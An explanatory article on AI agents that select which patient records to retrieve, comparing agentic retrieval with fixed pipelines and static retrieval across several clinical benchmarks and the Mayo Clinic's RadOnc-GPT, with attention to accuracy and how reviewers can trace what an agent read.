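# AI Agents That Choose Which Records to Read: Accuracy, Transparency and Oversight in Clinical Data Retrieval

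## What does it mean for an AI agent to choose which records to read?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about a patient if they have the patient's medical records to work from. Their answers depend on which records they receive, because a model cannot take into account a scan report it never receives. In many systems, a developer writes a rule beforehand that selects the records. An AI agent is a language model that makes the selection itself. It runs in a loop, requesting a record, reading the result, and then requesting another or stopping. Research on such agents in medicine is recent. Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, searched the literature from January 2015 to December 2025 and found 43 studies that met their definition, 36 of them from 2025. Most of those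 studies took place in simulations or laboratories, and few in clinics.

### What a chart contains, and why a model may use it badly

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's digital chart. Part of it is coded data, such as laboratory results, blood pressure readings, diagnosis codes and prescriptions. The rest is free text, such as clinic notes and the reports that radiologists and pathologists write. The information needed to answer a question may be in any of these, or spread across several. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose decline appears as "forgetfulness" in a primary-care note, as "getting lost" in a neurology note five years later, and as "apathy" in a psychiatric note three years after that.

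Charts are also long. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from the records of 976 pregnancies at one Chinese hospital. At the average decision point, the chart held 479 laboratory results, 82 readings of vital signs such as blood pressure, 25 clinical notes, 6 ultrasound reports and 3 medication entries. As text, this came to about 30,800 tokens, the words or word fragments that models process. These histories covered only about six months, whereas a cancer patient's chart can cover decades.

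Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens that it can take in at one time, and some charts simply do not fit. The researchers behind *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) found that a single coded event, turned into text, took a median of 7.41 tokens. They had a window of 16,000 tokens to fill, so they kept each patient's most recent events, up to 2,048 of them, and dropped the rest. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) covers charts of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens, and models with a nominal limit of 8,192 did substantially worse on the longer ones. (The patients with long charts also differed from the others, so length may not deserve all the blame.)

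Many newer models have far larger windows, but they can still answer less accurately when given the whole chart. Xiang and colleagues tested 17 models, all with room for at least 75,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the average history. They asked each model the same multiple-choice questions twice, once with the relevant facts already picked out and once with the full history up to the date in question. Every model did worse with the full history, by between 7.6 and 22.7 percentage points, and accuracy fell as the histories got longer.

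Some of this looks like noise, meaning irrelevant material that gets in the way. Three models, all medically trained, scored lower with the full history than with a single day's records. Xiang and colleagues link this to smaller context windows, but window size can't fully explain it, because two other models with windows of about the same size did better with the full history.

### How a model requests a record

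A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a chart by itself. The developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. For example, one tool might return all radiology reports after a given date. The model writes a structured request, called a tool call, with the tool's name and the date filled in. The model runs nothing on its own, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange and says that the model then receives the tool definitions, the original prompt, its own call and the call's output. The model therefore has the earlier results in its input when it writes its next request. Because every request passes through software that the developer controls, that software can block a request or keep a copy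 of it.

The agent loop repeats this exchange. Its usual form comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between a thought (a line or two of written reasoning), an action, and an observation (whatever the action returned). The model answered questions by consulting Wikipedia through three actions. *Search* returned the first five sentences of a page, *lookup* returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and *finish* ended the task with an answer.

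In their notation, the model picks its action aₜ at step t from the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is every observation and action so far. A thought has no effect on the outside world and returns no observation, but it becomes part of the context, so it can change what the model does next.

Health agents still follow this pattern. The agent in *RubricsTree* (2026), which works with laboratory results and data from wearable devices, identifies what it doesn't know, calls a tool to fetch that information, reads the result, and checks whether it has enough information for a sound answer.

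### One question, three designs

An agent might be asked whether cancer has come back in a man who had radiotherapy for prostate cancer six years ago. One sign of recurrence is a rise in PSA, a protein that doctors measure in the blood. *RadOnc-GPT* (Holmes, Hao and colleagues, 2025) counted a level 2 ng/mL above the lowest value since treatment as such a rise. So the answer may depend on a recent blood test, another from years ago, and any scans or biopsies that followed.

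The simplest design gives the model the whole chart, so nobody selects records. The chart includes the lowest PSA value, along with every flu vaccination and knee X-ray. If the chart exceeds the context window, however, some records must be left out, and a rule that keeps the newest ones would tend to drop the old PSA value early. A developer who sets such a rule is selecting records, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

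Static retrieval, the standard form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), makes one search and passes the results to the model. Xiang and colleagues tried all three designs on the same charts. For static retrieval, they cut each chart into chunks by date and used an embedding model to turn each chunk, and the question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software then ranked the chunks by how closely their numbers matched the question's, and the language model received the top ten.

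Here the developer determines which records the model reads by fixing the chunk size, the similarity measure and the number of chunks retrieved, which is ten. For the prostate patient, a note containing the words "no evidence of recurrence" would probably match the question well, while a bare row of PSA values might not. If one of the ten chunks mentions a biopsy, the model cannot then request the result.

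A fixed pipeline is any system in which developers set the selection rule in advance. Static retrieval is one kind, and a system that sends the model all oncology notes from the past two years would be another.

In runtime retrieval, the model selects which records to read. It might begin with the treatment summary, find the date when radiotherapy ended, and request every PSA result since then. The results show a rise last spring, so it requests scans from after that date. A scan report describes a suspicious lymph node and recommends a biopsy, so the model requests the pathology report and then answers the question. No developer specified this sequence in advance, and it might have been only two requests long for a patient whose PSA had stayed flat.

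Xiang and colleagues' highest-scoring design was an agent with a tool for a patient overview and a search tool that accepted queries in the model's own words. It could take at most 20 turns. Outside medicine, The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* describes the same idea under the name "just in time". The agent keeps short references to the data and loads the data only when it needs them.

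### Degrees of discretion

In practice, a model can have more or less choice over which records it reads, though these designs make the choice look all or nothing. The word "agent" is little help in judging how much choice a model had, because definitions vary. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves it for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use, and uses "workflow" for systems that follow predefined code paths. Xu and colleagues define it more broadly, counting a healthcare system as an agent if it has any one of four properties, such as running in several steps where the output of one affects the next. A system could meet that definition and still fetch the same records for every patient. Njei and colleagues exclude RAG systems that lack what they term autonomous orchestration. To find out who picked the records, a reader has to look at the tools and the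 prompt.

A model can read only the records its tools return, so if no tool returns pathology reports, it cannot read them. Tools also differ in how much choice they give the model. With a tool that returns all urology notes, the model decides only whether to use it, whereas a free-text search lets the model look for anything. Even with a free-text search, the model does not fully control what it reads. In the agent that Xiang and colleagues tested, the model wrote the query, but a similarity ranking that the developers chose determined which chunks came back.

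Within those limits, the prompt can further narrow the agent's choice of records. For example, the recurrence prompt for RadOnc-GPT specifies the types of record to fetch and leaves the model to determine whether the diagnosis also requires urology or ear, nose and throat notes.

In the most limited cases, a model might choose only the order in which it opens a fixed set of records, or only when to stop. Choosing when to stop also affects which records the model reads. If it goes through ten records in a set order and stops after the second, it has in effect chosen not to read the other eight.

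### Reading a record and ordering a test

An agent choosing which records to read is working only with records that already exist. Reading a record exposes private information to the system, but it does not physically affect the patient or add medical information to the chart. Ordering a new scan or biopsy does add information, but it takes time and money and sometimes carries risk, so it calls for different safeguards. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) gives the example of orders that stay in draft until a person approves them.

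The research literature can blur this distinction. Some studies replay past hospital admissions and let the model "order" tests as it goes. No new tests are run, and the software usually just reveals the result if it is on file. Such a study measures how well a model chooses among existing results, which already reflect what the original doctors thought worth checking. It is much weaker evidence of whether the model would order tests sensibly for a new patient.

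### What a reviewer may want to know

Suppose the agent concludes that the prostate cancer has not returned, and a doctor checking its work asks which records it opened. Two kinds of document help answer this question. The hospital's access log lists which account opened which record and when. The agent's trace lists its tool calls in order, with their inputs and results.

Knowing which records influenced the answer is harder, because a model can open a record and make no visible use of it. In one case from *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks in health-record systems, the patient was a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands were underactive because of a pituitary problem. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, retrieved a diagnosis code for her condition but left it out of its output. It then diagnosed a different form of the disease and recommended a drug she did not need.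 A log would list the code among the data retrieved, but it could not show whether the model had overlooked the code or had considered it and set it aside.

Yao and colleagues suggested that people could inspect a model's written thoughts to understand the basis of its actions. For an agent that retrieves records, those actions include opening one record and passing over another. Inspection works only if the written thoughts reflect what actually drove the choice. An agent might write that it opened a record to rule out a recurrence, but a plausible explanation is not proof that this was the reason.

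A fixed pipeline makes it easier to establish which records the model received and why, but not which of them shaped the answer. A rule selects the records, so a reviewer with the rule, the software version and the chart as it stood that day can reproduce the list and see why each record was selected. In one variant of static retrieval, Xiang and colleagues favoured recent records by multiplying each chunk's similarity score by 1 + 0.3 × i/(n − 1), where n is the number of chunks and i runs from 0 for the oldest to n − 1 for the newest. The newest chunk got a 30% bonus and the oldest got none. This weighting may be a poor clinical reason for leaving out an old PSA value, but it is the actual reason, and anyone can read it and object to it.

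With an agent, the list of records depends on what the model requested in that run. Good design can still make it largely clear which records were read. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system at a Japanese university hospital in which the model opens hospital documents by their location instead of receiving fragments from a search. Its developers argue that this makes clear what the model has read and where it came from. This is harder in systems that combine many tools and services, and *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* notes that they often lack a continuous record from one step to the next. A developer can fix that by saving the trace. The agent's reasons for choosing records are harder to establish because there is no rule to look up. A reviewer has only the model's own account and whatever tests they can devise to check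 it.

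## How does the agent decide what to open next and when to stop?

An agent chooses each request based on what the earlier ones returned, rather than working through a list drawn up in advance.

*PhysicianBench* sets this out formally, using the standard mathematics of decisions under incomplete information. The whole chart is a hidden state, and the agent learns about it only from what its requests return. In the notation used above for ReAct, with the question as the first observation o₁, each turn has three steps:

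1. The model picks an action: aₜ ~ π(a | cₜ).
2. The software carries out the action on the chart and returns a result, oₜ₊₁.
3. The result joins the context: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).

The agent's policy, π, gives a probability to each possible action, which is either a request that the tools allow or "stop". The sign ~ means that the software draws one action according to these probabilities. The loop repeats until the software draws "stop".

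The model's training, its instructions and the descriptions of its tools determine π, which nobody writes down. Developers can set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most likely next token. *EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used this setting for an agent that queries hospital databases. The setting makes the agent's choices more repeatable but doesn't produce a rule that a reviewer could read.

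The probability of a whole reading sequence is the product π(a₁ | c₁) × π(a₂ | c₂) × … × π(a_T | c_T), where a_T is "stop". Every factor after the first depends on earlier results, so one different value in the first result can change everything the agent reads after it.

### How one result changes the rest of the reading

Sometimes a result shows the agent that it needs another record. The agent in *RubricsTree* might fetch a patient's blood glucose to calculate insulin resistance, a measure of how poorly the body responds to insulin. The calculation also needs a fasting insulin level, so the agent then fetches that too.

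Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *FHIR-AgentBench*, measured how much the necessary reading varies between questions. Their test has 2,931 questions, each about one real, de-identified patient. The records follow FHIR, a standard format that divides a chart into "resources", such as a single laboratory result or prescription. The average patient had about 9,000 resources. Four-fifths of the questions needed two or fewer, but the most demanding needed 2,257. The wording of a question gave little indication of how many it needed, because the same question could require very different numbers for two patients, so an agent has to look in the record to find out.

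An early mistake can also make the final answer wrong. For one question in that test, the agent had to count how many times staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output (the measured drainage from a surgical opening in the abdomen) since a certain date. It requested the patient's procedures, received 98 of them, found no match and answered 0. The correct answer was 68. The measurements were stored under observations, a category the agent never opened.

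Stopping after an empty result seemed reasonable here, and it often is. About 24% of the questions that Lee and colleagues generated had no matching data, so an agent that refused to accept "none" would also make mistakes. This agent needed to search a different category before answering zero.

### What ends the search

Most of these systems have no separate check that the agent has read enough. Shi and colleagues ended a run when the model wrote "TERMINATE" or after ten steps. *PhysicianBench* limits the number of steps and uses software to detect when an agent is stuck in a loop. Step limits and loop detection stop an agent that runs too long, but they don't prevent it from stopping too early. *RubricsTree* checks for missing information, but it relies on the model to determine whether anything is missing.

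Because the policy is a set of probabilities, two runs on the same chart can differ. The best agent in *PhysicianBench*, running on GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt but only 28% on all three attempts. The tasks took an average of 27 tool calls and included prescribing drugs and writing notes, so differences in which records the agent opened explain only some of that gap, and the published scores don't show how much.

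### RadOnc-GPT's approved functions

RadOnc-GPT is an example of an agent making these choices in a working hospital system. Holmes and colleagues built it at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, to label patients' outcomes for research, which staff normally do by reading through charts. They reported on it in October 2025. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

The model can act only through functions that the developers have approved, including separate ones for treatment details, diagnoses, clinical notes, radiology reports, pathology reports and messages. The developers kept each function narrow because one that returned the whole chart could fill the context window in a single call. A request for urology notes after a given date returns much less. If a function finds nothing, it returns a message to that effect.

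None of these functions uses a similarity search. Holmes and colleagues argue that the agent doesn't need one, because the hospital's record system already files each note with its date, author and specialty, so software can find urology notes by their label. The model then receives whole notes, so related facts aren't split across chunks, but many of the notes may be irrelevant. In the prompts, the model filters notes by type and date but not by content, so it can't retrieve only the notes that mention a rising PSA.

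Holmes and colleagues also argue that larger context windows are making RAG less necessary. They say GPT-4o can handle 1 million tokens, but their own study capped the conversation at 95,000.

### The recurrence prompt

To find out whether a patient's cancer had come back, Holmes and colleagues used one prompt for both prostate cancer and head-and-neck cancer. It sets out the reading in stages:

1. Fetch the treatment details and the diagnoses.
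2. Write down when the first course of treatment ended, what the diagnoses are, and whether they call for urology notes or for ear, nose and throat (ENT) notes.
3. Fetch everything else at once, going back only to the end of that first course. If the chart has no treatment details, leave out the date limit.

The result of the first stage therefore determines the reading list for the third:

| Records | Prostate patient | Head-and-neck patient |
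|---|---|---|
| Treatment details and diagnoses | Yes | Yes |
| Radiation oncology, pathology and radiology notes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiology reports | Yes | Yes |
| Urology notes | Yes | No |
| ENT notes | No | Yes |

RadOnc-GPT's choice of records is only slightly path-dependent. Holmes and colleagues call the system autonomous, and define an agent as a system that determines for itself which functions to call and when to stop, but the prompt names nearly every record. The model's main choice is whether to add urology notes, ENT notes, both or neither. An ordinary program could make much the same choice from the diagnosis codes, for example by fetching urology notes whenever C61, the code for prostate cancer, appears.

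The instruction to fetch everything else at once narrows the model's choices further. If a radiology report recommends a biopsy, the model reads that advice only after it has sent its other requests. It could still make another call, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to do so, and Holmes and colleagues don't report how often the model did this.

For prostate patients, the prompt requires a timeline that includes PSA values but doesn't specify where to find them. None of the representative functions that Holmes and colleagues list retrieves laboratory results. The values probably came from the notes, in which case the model depended on a doctor having written them down.

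Another prompt, for osteoradionecrosis (bone damage in the jaw after radiotherapy), leaves the model even less to decide. It lists the patient's details, diagnoses and treatments, two kinds of report and five types of note, and sets no conditions for opening them.

The narrow choice may well be a strength. Doctors gave frequent feedback while Holmes and colleagues developed the prompts, and a reading plan shaped by experienced doctors is probably safer than one GPT-4o makes up for each patient. But the agent's results are weak evidence of how well a model chooses records when nobody has told it what to read.

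RadOnc-GPT has since gone into daily use. *The Daily Dose* (Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at three Mayo campuses that has the agent summarise each patient due that day and emails the summaries to the doctor in the morning. The agent still ran on GPT-4o, and its prompt again names the types of record to fetch. The model has more freedom when looking for clinical trials, because it writes its own search terms from the diagnosis and treatment and searches repeatedly.

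One month after launch, 55 of 110 staff answered a survey. Most found the summaries easy to use, but some reported that the summaries could be wrong or could miss critically important information. The survey can't establish the cause. The agent may not have fetched the information or may have overlooked it after fetching it, and some of it may have been in records from other hospitals.

### What the model loses before it answers

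A third possibility is that the agent fetched a record and the software then cut it. Once a conversation passes 95,000 tokens, RadOnc-GPT prunes it, leaving the instructions at the start whole. The software removes 250 words at a time from the end of the oldest message, recounting the tokens after each cut, until the conversation fits or that message is down to 10,000 tokens. If the conversation is still too long, it moves on to the next oldest message. If every message has reached 10,000 tokens and the conversation still doesn't fit, the software lowers that minimum by 2,500 tokens and continues.

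Each function returns its results with the newest records first, so cutting from the end removes the oldest records. Suppose that a conversation holds these messages, in this order:

- instructions, 3,000 tokens
- treatment details and diagnoses, 2,000 tokens
- radiation oncology notes, 45,000 tokens
- urology notes, 30,000 tokens
- radiology reports, 30,000 tokens

The total is 110,000 tokens, 15,000 over the limit. The treatment details are too short to prune, so all the cuts come from the radiation oncology notes. At roughly four tokens for every three words, pruning takes 45 passes. The model loses the oldest third of those notes and keeps every urology note and radiology report. The radiation oncology notes lose text because they arrived first, regardless of their relevance.

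For the man whose radiotherapy ended six years ago, the missing third could include his lowest PSA value, which a more recent note may or may not repeat.

The agent can fetch more records than the model has available when it answers. In the recurrence prompt, most of the records arrive together, and the software may cut the older ones before the model processes them. A list of function calls would still include the full request, so a reviewer also needs a copy of the text the model processed. Holmes and colleagues describe pruning as rare but don't report how many patients it affected, so it is unclear whether it caused any of the agent's errors. *PhysicianBench* also shortens results that are too long, so the issue is not limited to one hospital.

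### How well RadOnc-GPT did

Holmes and colleagues tested the agent on 895 patients. For 500 of them, it only had to fetch and copy out demographic and treatment data. It matched the database on every demographic field, and on treatment courses for 497 of the 500. In an early run, the model sometimes cut off part of a course's identifying code, a fault the developers corrected. This test is a useful check on the functions and the model's copying, but it involved no choice of records because the prompt named both functions to call.

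For the other 395 patients, the agent had to judge whether radiotherapy had damaged the jawbone (233 patients) or whether prostate cancer (80) or head-and-neck cancer (82) had come back. Its answers matched the reference labels, which clinical staff had assigned by reading the charts, for 87.8% of these patients. Oncologists reviewed the 48 disagreements and attributed 30 to errors in the reference labels and 13 to errors by the agent. They could not resolve the other five. With the 30 labels corrected, Holmes and colleagues put the agent's accuracy at 95.4%.

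The review could not have lowered that score, because all 48 disagreements already counted as errors by the agent. Each could only stay an error, become a correct answer or be excluded. Nobody re-examined the 347 patients on whom the agent and the label agreed, although both could have been wrong, for instance if a misleading note had led the staff and the model to the same mistake.

Only one oncologist reviewed each dataset. Holmes and colleagues write that the agent's rationales made the review easier, and they describe no blinding, so the oncologists may have read the rationales before deciding whether the agent was right. Of the 30 label errors, 25 came from the jawbone dataset and so depend on one person's judgement. In the prostate dataset, the reviewer found four errors by the agent and two in the labels.

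The published counts don't quite add up, either. The results table shows 18 errors after the review (14 false positives and four false negatives), but Holmes and colleagues attribute only 13 to the agent in the text. The difference of five equals the number of unresolved cases, so perhaps they removed those cases from the patient total but left them in the error count. If the text is right, the agent was correct for 377 of 390 patients, or 96.7%, and the table may slightly understate its accuracy.

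A more serious limitation is that the study didn't compare the agent with a fixed pipeline. A program that fetched the same records by diagnosis code and passed them to GPT-4o might have scored just as well. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o could label outcomes at one hospital group from records that people had largely chosen in advance, but it gives no evidence that the model's own choice of records improved the labels.

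### Agents that write their own queries

RadOnc-GPT's developers wrote the code that fetches each type of record. Other agents write this code themselves, so they can retrieve almost anything in the database. EHRAgent, which Shi and colleagues built on GPT-4, is an early example. It receives descriptions of the database's tables and columns and four worked examples, which it can replace with questions it has already solved that are similar to the current one. It lists the tables and columns that seem relevant, then writes a short program to get the answer. Software runs the program and returns a result or an error message. After an error, the model suggests a likely cause and rewrites the program.

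For instance, to find the length of patient 28020's last hospital stay, it wrote this query in SQL, a standard database language:

`SELECT ADMITTIME, DISCHTIME FROM admissions WHERE SUBJECT_ID=28020 ORDER BY ADMITTIME DESC LIMIT 1`

This sorts the patient's admissions from latest to earliest and takes the admission and discharge times from the first one. A line of Python then calculates the time between them.

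Shi and colleagues tested EHRAgent on 580 questions about MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. It produced a program that ran for 85.86% of the questions, but a correct answer for only 58.97%, so nearly a third of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer. Error messages help the agent repair a program that crashes, but a program that searches the wrong table can run without an error. When the researchers removed the step in which the model first writes out the relevant tables and columns, the share of questions answered correctly fell to 33.66%. These tests used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

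Later systems keep the same loop. *Generating Querying Code from Text for Multi-Modal Electronic Health Record* (2025) describes an agent that rewrites its query after each error until it has a valid one or runs out of attempts. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Precision Querying and Retrieval-Augmented Knowledge Extraction* (2026), a model turns questions into Python code, which runs in a controlled environment.

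An agent that writes its own queries can also read the records of patients other than the one it was asked about. *MedAssist* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds on EHRAgent to produce patient summaries. In its demonstration, for a 14-year-old with scoliosis and mild asthma, the agent searched the database for similar patients and retrieved the treatments and outcomes of 22 of them. RadOnc-GPT's recurrence prompt, by contrast, concerns a single patient's chart.

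### Which kind of request is easier to check?

A call to an approved function is easy to follow. A doctor who sees a request for urology notes since March 2019 knows what the agent asked for, and can object that it should have gone back further. The call is less helpful for finding out which notes mattered, because it might return sixty of them. If a function misses a type of record, it does so for every patient, and the developers can fix it once.

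A query is more precise because it specifies the rows, columns and conditions, but a reviewer has to read code and know how that database stores its data to judge it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the agent had to find when a patient's respiratory rate first dropped below 23 that day. It searched for the measurement's code in LOINC, a standard coding system for tests and measurements, but the database used its own code, 220210. The search returned nothing, and the agent reported that there was no such measurement, although the chart had one from 2 a.m. The query looked sensible, so a reviewer who saw only the query and its empty result would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

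Lee and colleagues also compared the two approaches, giving OpenAI's o4-mini one retrieval step per question. The model retrieved 43% of the resources it needed when it wrote its own queries, and 58% when it used ready-made functions that fetched every resource of a given type. Its queries tended to be too specific, but they brought back slightly less irrelevant material. Despite missing more records, the model answered 25% of questions correctly with its own queries, against 22% with the functions, though both scores are poor.

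Code also makes it less clear whether an agent has read a record. In the ostomy case, a program filtered the 98 procedures and found no match. Such a program can check every record and give the model only a count. The access log would then list records whose contents the model never saw.

An agent can keep some of the flexibility and still produce something a reviewer can read. One way is to have the model choose from a short list of scored options. Another is used in *CodeClinic* (2026), where the model explores the database with its own SQL queries and then writes a Python function that retrieves the information a clinical guideline calls for. The finished function can serve as a fixed pipeline, and a reviewer can check its code before it runs on any patient's chart.

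## Are answers more accurate when the agent chooses its own records?

Answers are sometimes modestly more accurate when the agent chooses its own records. The clearest evidence comes from Xiang and colleagues, who tested the same models on the same questions and charts, changing only how the models read the charts.

The test has 1,500 four-option questions, each about a clinical decision at a particular date in a pregnancy. The correct answers follow from rules in textbooks and clinical guidelines. Three obstetrics residents who had not helped build the test checked 100 of the questions. In their combined verdicts, 96 of the answers were correct, one was incorrect and three were uncertain.

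For this comparison, Xiang and colleagues used three fairly small models from the Qwen3.5 family. The averages were:

| How the model read the chart | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 59.6% | 30,951 |
| Static retrieval | 58.9% | 4,308 |
| Static retrieval favouring recent records | 59.2% | 4,089 |
| Rolling summary | 57.9% | 61,968 |
| Agent | 64.2% | 35,786 |

For the rolling summary, the model read the history a week at a time and updated its summary after each week. It then answered from the summary and the last week's records. The token count is so high because it covers every round.

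Xiang and colleagues resampled the questions many times to estimate how much of each difference could be due to chance. The agent was 4.53 percentage points more accurate than the full-history design, with a 95% margin of ±1.60. Static retrieval was 0.71 points less accurate than the full-history design, with a margin of ±1.44, so those two may be equally accurate.

Xiang and colleagues don't give a margin of error for the agent's lead over static retrieval, but their figures allow a rough upper limit. The lead is 4.53 + 0.71 = 5.24 points, and its margin of error should be no larger than the sum of the margins for those two differences, 3.04 points. The lead is therefore unlikely to be chance. The true margins may be somewhat wider than published, because they describe pairing results by question but not grouping them by patient, and most models that got one question about a patient wrong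 did worse on the next question about the same patient.

The agent still scored well below the 75.1% that the same three models averaged when given only the relevant facts. Their average was 15.5 points lower when they read the full history, and the agent recovered 4.6 of those points, or about 30%. It used 8.3 times as many tokens as static retrieval, but only 16% more than reading the full history.

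### Why the agent did better with older evidence

Xiang and colleagues sorted the questions by the evidence they required. Some needed a single item, such as one abnormal test result. Others needed several items from about the same time, and the hardest needed records from earlier visits, typically more than a week old.

| Evidence required | Full history | Static retrieval | Static, favouring recent records | Agent |
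|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 61.3% | 58.8% | 60.6% | 63.8% |
| Several items from about the same time | 59.9% | 59.7% | 60.1% | 65.1% |
| Items from earlier visits | 56.4% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 62.1% |

The agent's lead over the full history was 2.5 points on the easiest group, 5.2 on the middle one and 5.7 on the hardest. This fits how each design searches. For example, a question about high blood pressure in week 34 can depend on whether the patient already had it before week 20. An agent that finds a high reading in week 34 can then search for early readings, and then for protein in the urine. Static retrieval may return ten chunks that all come from week 20 or later.

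Favouring recent records makes an early reading even less likely to be retrieved. Suppose the oldest chunk in a chart has a similarity score of 0.60 and the newest has 0.50. The newest chunk gets the full 30% bonus, which raises its score to 0.65 and puts it ahead of the better match. That can help when the answer is in the latest blood test. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.6% on the one-item questions, but fell from 56.8% to 54.5% on the questions about earlier visits.

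These differences are small, however. The published percentages imply that the hardest group had only about 300 questions, so a fall of 2.3 points is about seven questions per model. Because that group is a fifth the size of the whole test, its margins of error would be more than twice as wide. The agent's lead on the hardest group probably isn't due to chance, but these results are too imprecise to tell whether the difference between 5.7 and 5.2 points is real.

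### How fair was the comparison?

The wording of the questions may have put the static search at an unusual disadvantage. Xiang and colleagues wanted models to consult the chart, so their instructions for writing questions ruled out specific diagnoses and laboratory values and suggested neutral wording, such as "follow-up in a high-risk obstetric clinic". The static search used the text of the question as its query, so it may have had little to match, whereas the agent could write its own queries. A doctor who wants to know about a patient's blood pressure would normally mention blood pressure, and static search would probably do better with that question.

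A developer could also build a stronger fixed pipeline, such as one that always searches for blood pressure, urine protein and past diagnoses. Xiang and colleagues didn't test one. They didn't give each design the same number of tokens either, so it's unclear how static retrieval would have done with thirty chunks instead of ten. More chunks might not have helped much, since the full history contains every chunk and scored only 59.6%.

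The agent may also have scored higher because it had more steps to work in. Xiang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, but even so, an agent that takes several turns has some chance to work through a problem before it answers. The rolling summary also took many steps but scored lower than the full history, which suggests that extra steps alone don't raise accuracy. However, it used those steps to compress the chart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra steps.

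The choice of model may matter more than whether the agent chooses its own records. GPT-5.4-mini scored 64.9% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 68.7% when reading the full history, both above the small models' average of 64.2% as agents. Xiang and colleagues didn't run the stronger models as agents, so how much they would gain is unknown. The results also come from a single hospital's charts.

### A similar result on hospital notes

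In *EHRNavigator*, Qian, Giuffre and colleagues (2026) compared the same three designs on notes from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care database. The questions were about details of patients' medication, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

| Model | All notes | Static retrieval | EHRNavigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.66% | 44.48% | 52.44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.38% | 43.08% | 47.82% |

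Static retrieval did much better than the full notes here, but it made no clear difference in Xiang and colleagues' study. Both models are from 2024, and older models may perform worse on long inputs. A third model, Llama 3 70B, could take in only 8,192 tokens, a limit the notes often exceeded. It scored 9.59% with the full notes and 30.56% with retrieval.

EHRNavigator came out ahead of static retrieval for both models in the table, but it leaves fairly little to the model. Its steps run in a largely fixed order:

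1. Software picks the database tables whose descriptions best match the question.
2. The model writes a query, and rewrites it if it fails.
3. Software ranks passages from the notes, using both the question and the results of the query.
4. The model writes an answer from what the system has found.

Under Anthropic's narrower definition of an agent, this system is closer to a workflow. Its main advantage over static retrieval may be that it uses the result of one search to guide the next, which a developer can build into a fixed pipeline. The test is therefore better evidence for searching in stages than for letting a model direct the search.

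The exact-match scoring also makes the retrieval hard to judge. On questions that needed both tables and notes, Llama 3.1 scored 47.02% with EHRNavigator. Qian and colleagues then used 80% of the dataset to train the model that writes the answer, leaving the retrieval unchanged, and the score rose to 81.32%. So the untrained version lost most of its points because of how it wrote the answer, and some of the gap between EHRNavigator and static retrieval could have the same cause.

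MultimodalQA, a system that chooses its sources by predefined rules, also beat the untrained agent on those questions. It had been trained on the same dataset and scored 61.08%, while the untrained agent, GPT-4o with EHRNavigator, scored 51.04%. The trained agent beat both. For a narrow set of questions with a standard form of answer, training for the task seems to have mattered more than whether the agent chose its own records.

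EHRNavigator's advantage varied on questions that needed only the database tables. The comparison method gave GPT-4o a description of the whole database and had it write the query directly. EHRNavigator raised accuracy from 76.50% to 94.86% on one set of questions, but only from 82.81% to 84.23% on another. Part of the difference may come from details such as medication units. Qian and colleagues found that one model often left units out of its queries, and EHRNavigator shows its model a sample row from each table before it writes a query.

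They also tried the system on records at Yale New Haven Hospital, where it answered 86 of 100 questions from physicians correctly. They report no result for a simpler system on those questions. Eight of the 14 errors involved the wrong hospital visit. Typically, a physician asked about a patient's last visit, the chart didn't have the requested results for that visit, and the system answered from an earlier one. This is the opposite of the mistake in the ostomy case, where the agent accepted an empty result too soon. In these cases, a fixed rule that searched only the last visit would have correctly found nothing.

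### When more reading lowered accuracy

Lee and colleagues could not test models on full charts, because the average patient's records came to about 3 million tokens in FHIR format. Instead they compared a model that could make one retrieval request with a model that could make several. They also tested each version with and without the ability to write and run code on the retrieved records. The results for o4-mini were:

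| Design | Share of the necessary records retrieved | Share of retrieved records that were relevant | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 58% | 41% | 22% |
| Several requests | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| One request, with code | 58% | 41% | 33% |
| Several requests, with code | 68% | 35% | 50% |

Without code, the agent that made several requests found more of the records it needed but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by only two points, but accuracy also fell for the other three models that Lee and colleagues tested, by one to three points.

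Extra requests bring in irrelevant records, and the model then has to find the right values among them. Lee and colleagues found that when the agent had retrieved everything it needed, it answered more questions correctly if it had retrieved less irrelevant material. FHIR records are also hard to read as text because they often refer to other records. For example, an agent asked to count famotidine prescriptions found the right visit and 77 prescription records, but answered 0 because the drug's name was in separate records that the prescriptions referred to.

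A model can use code to filter thousands of entries without reading each one. With code, all four models scored 5 to 17 points higher when they made several requests. An agent that searches well may still need a tool to help it process what it finds.

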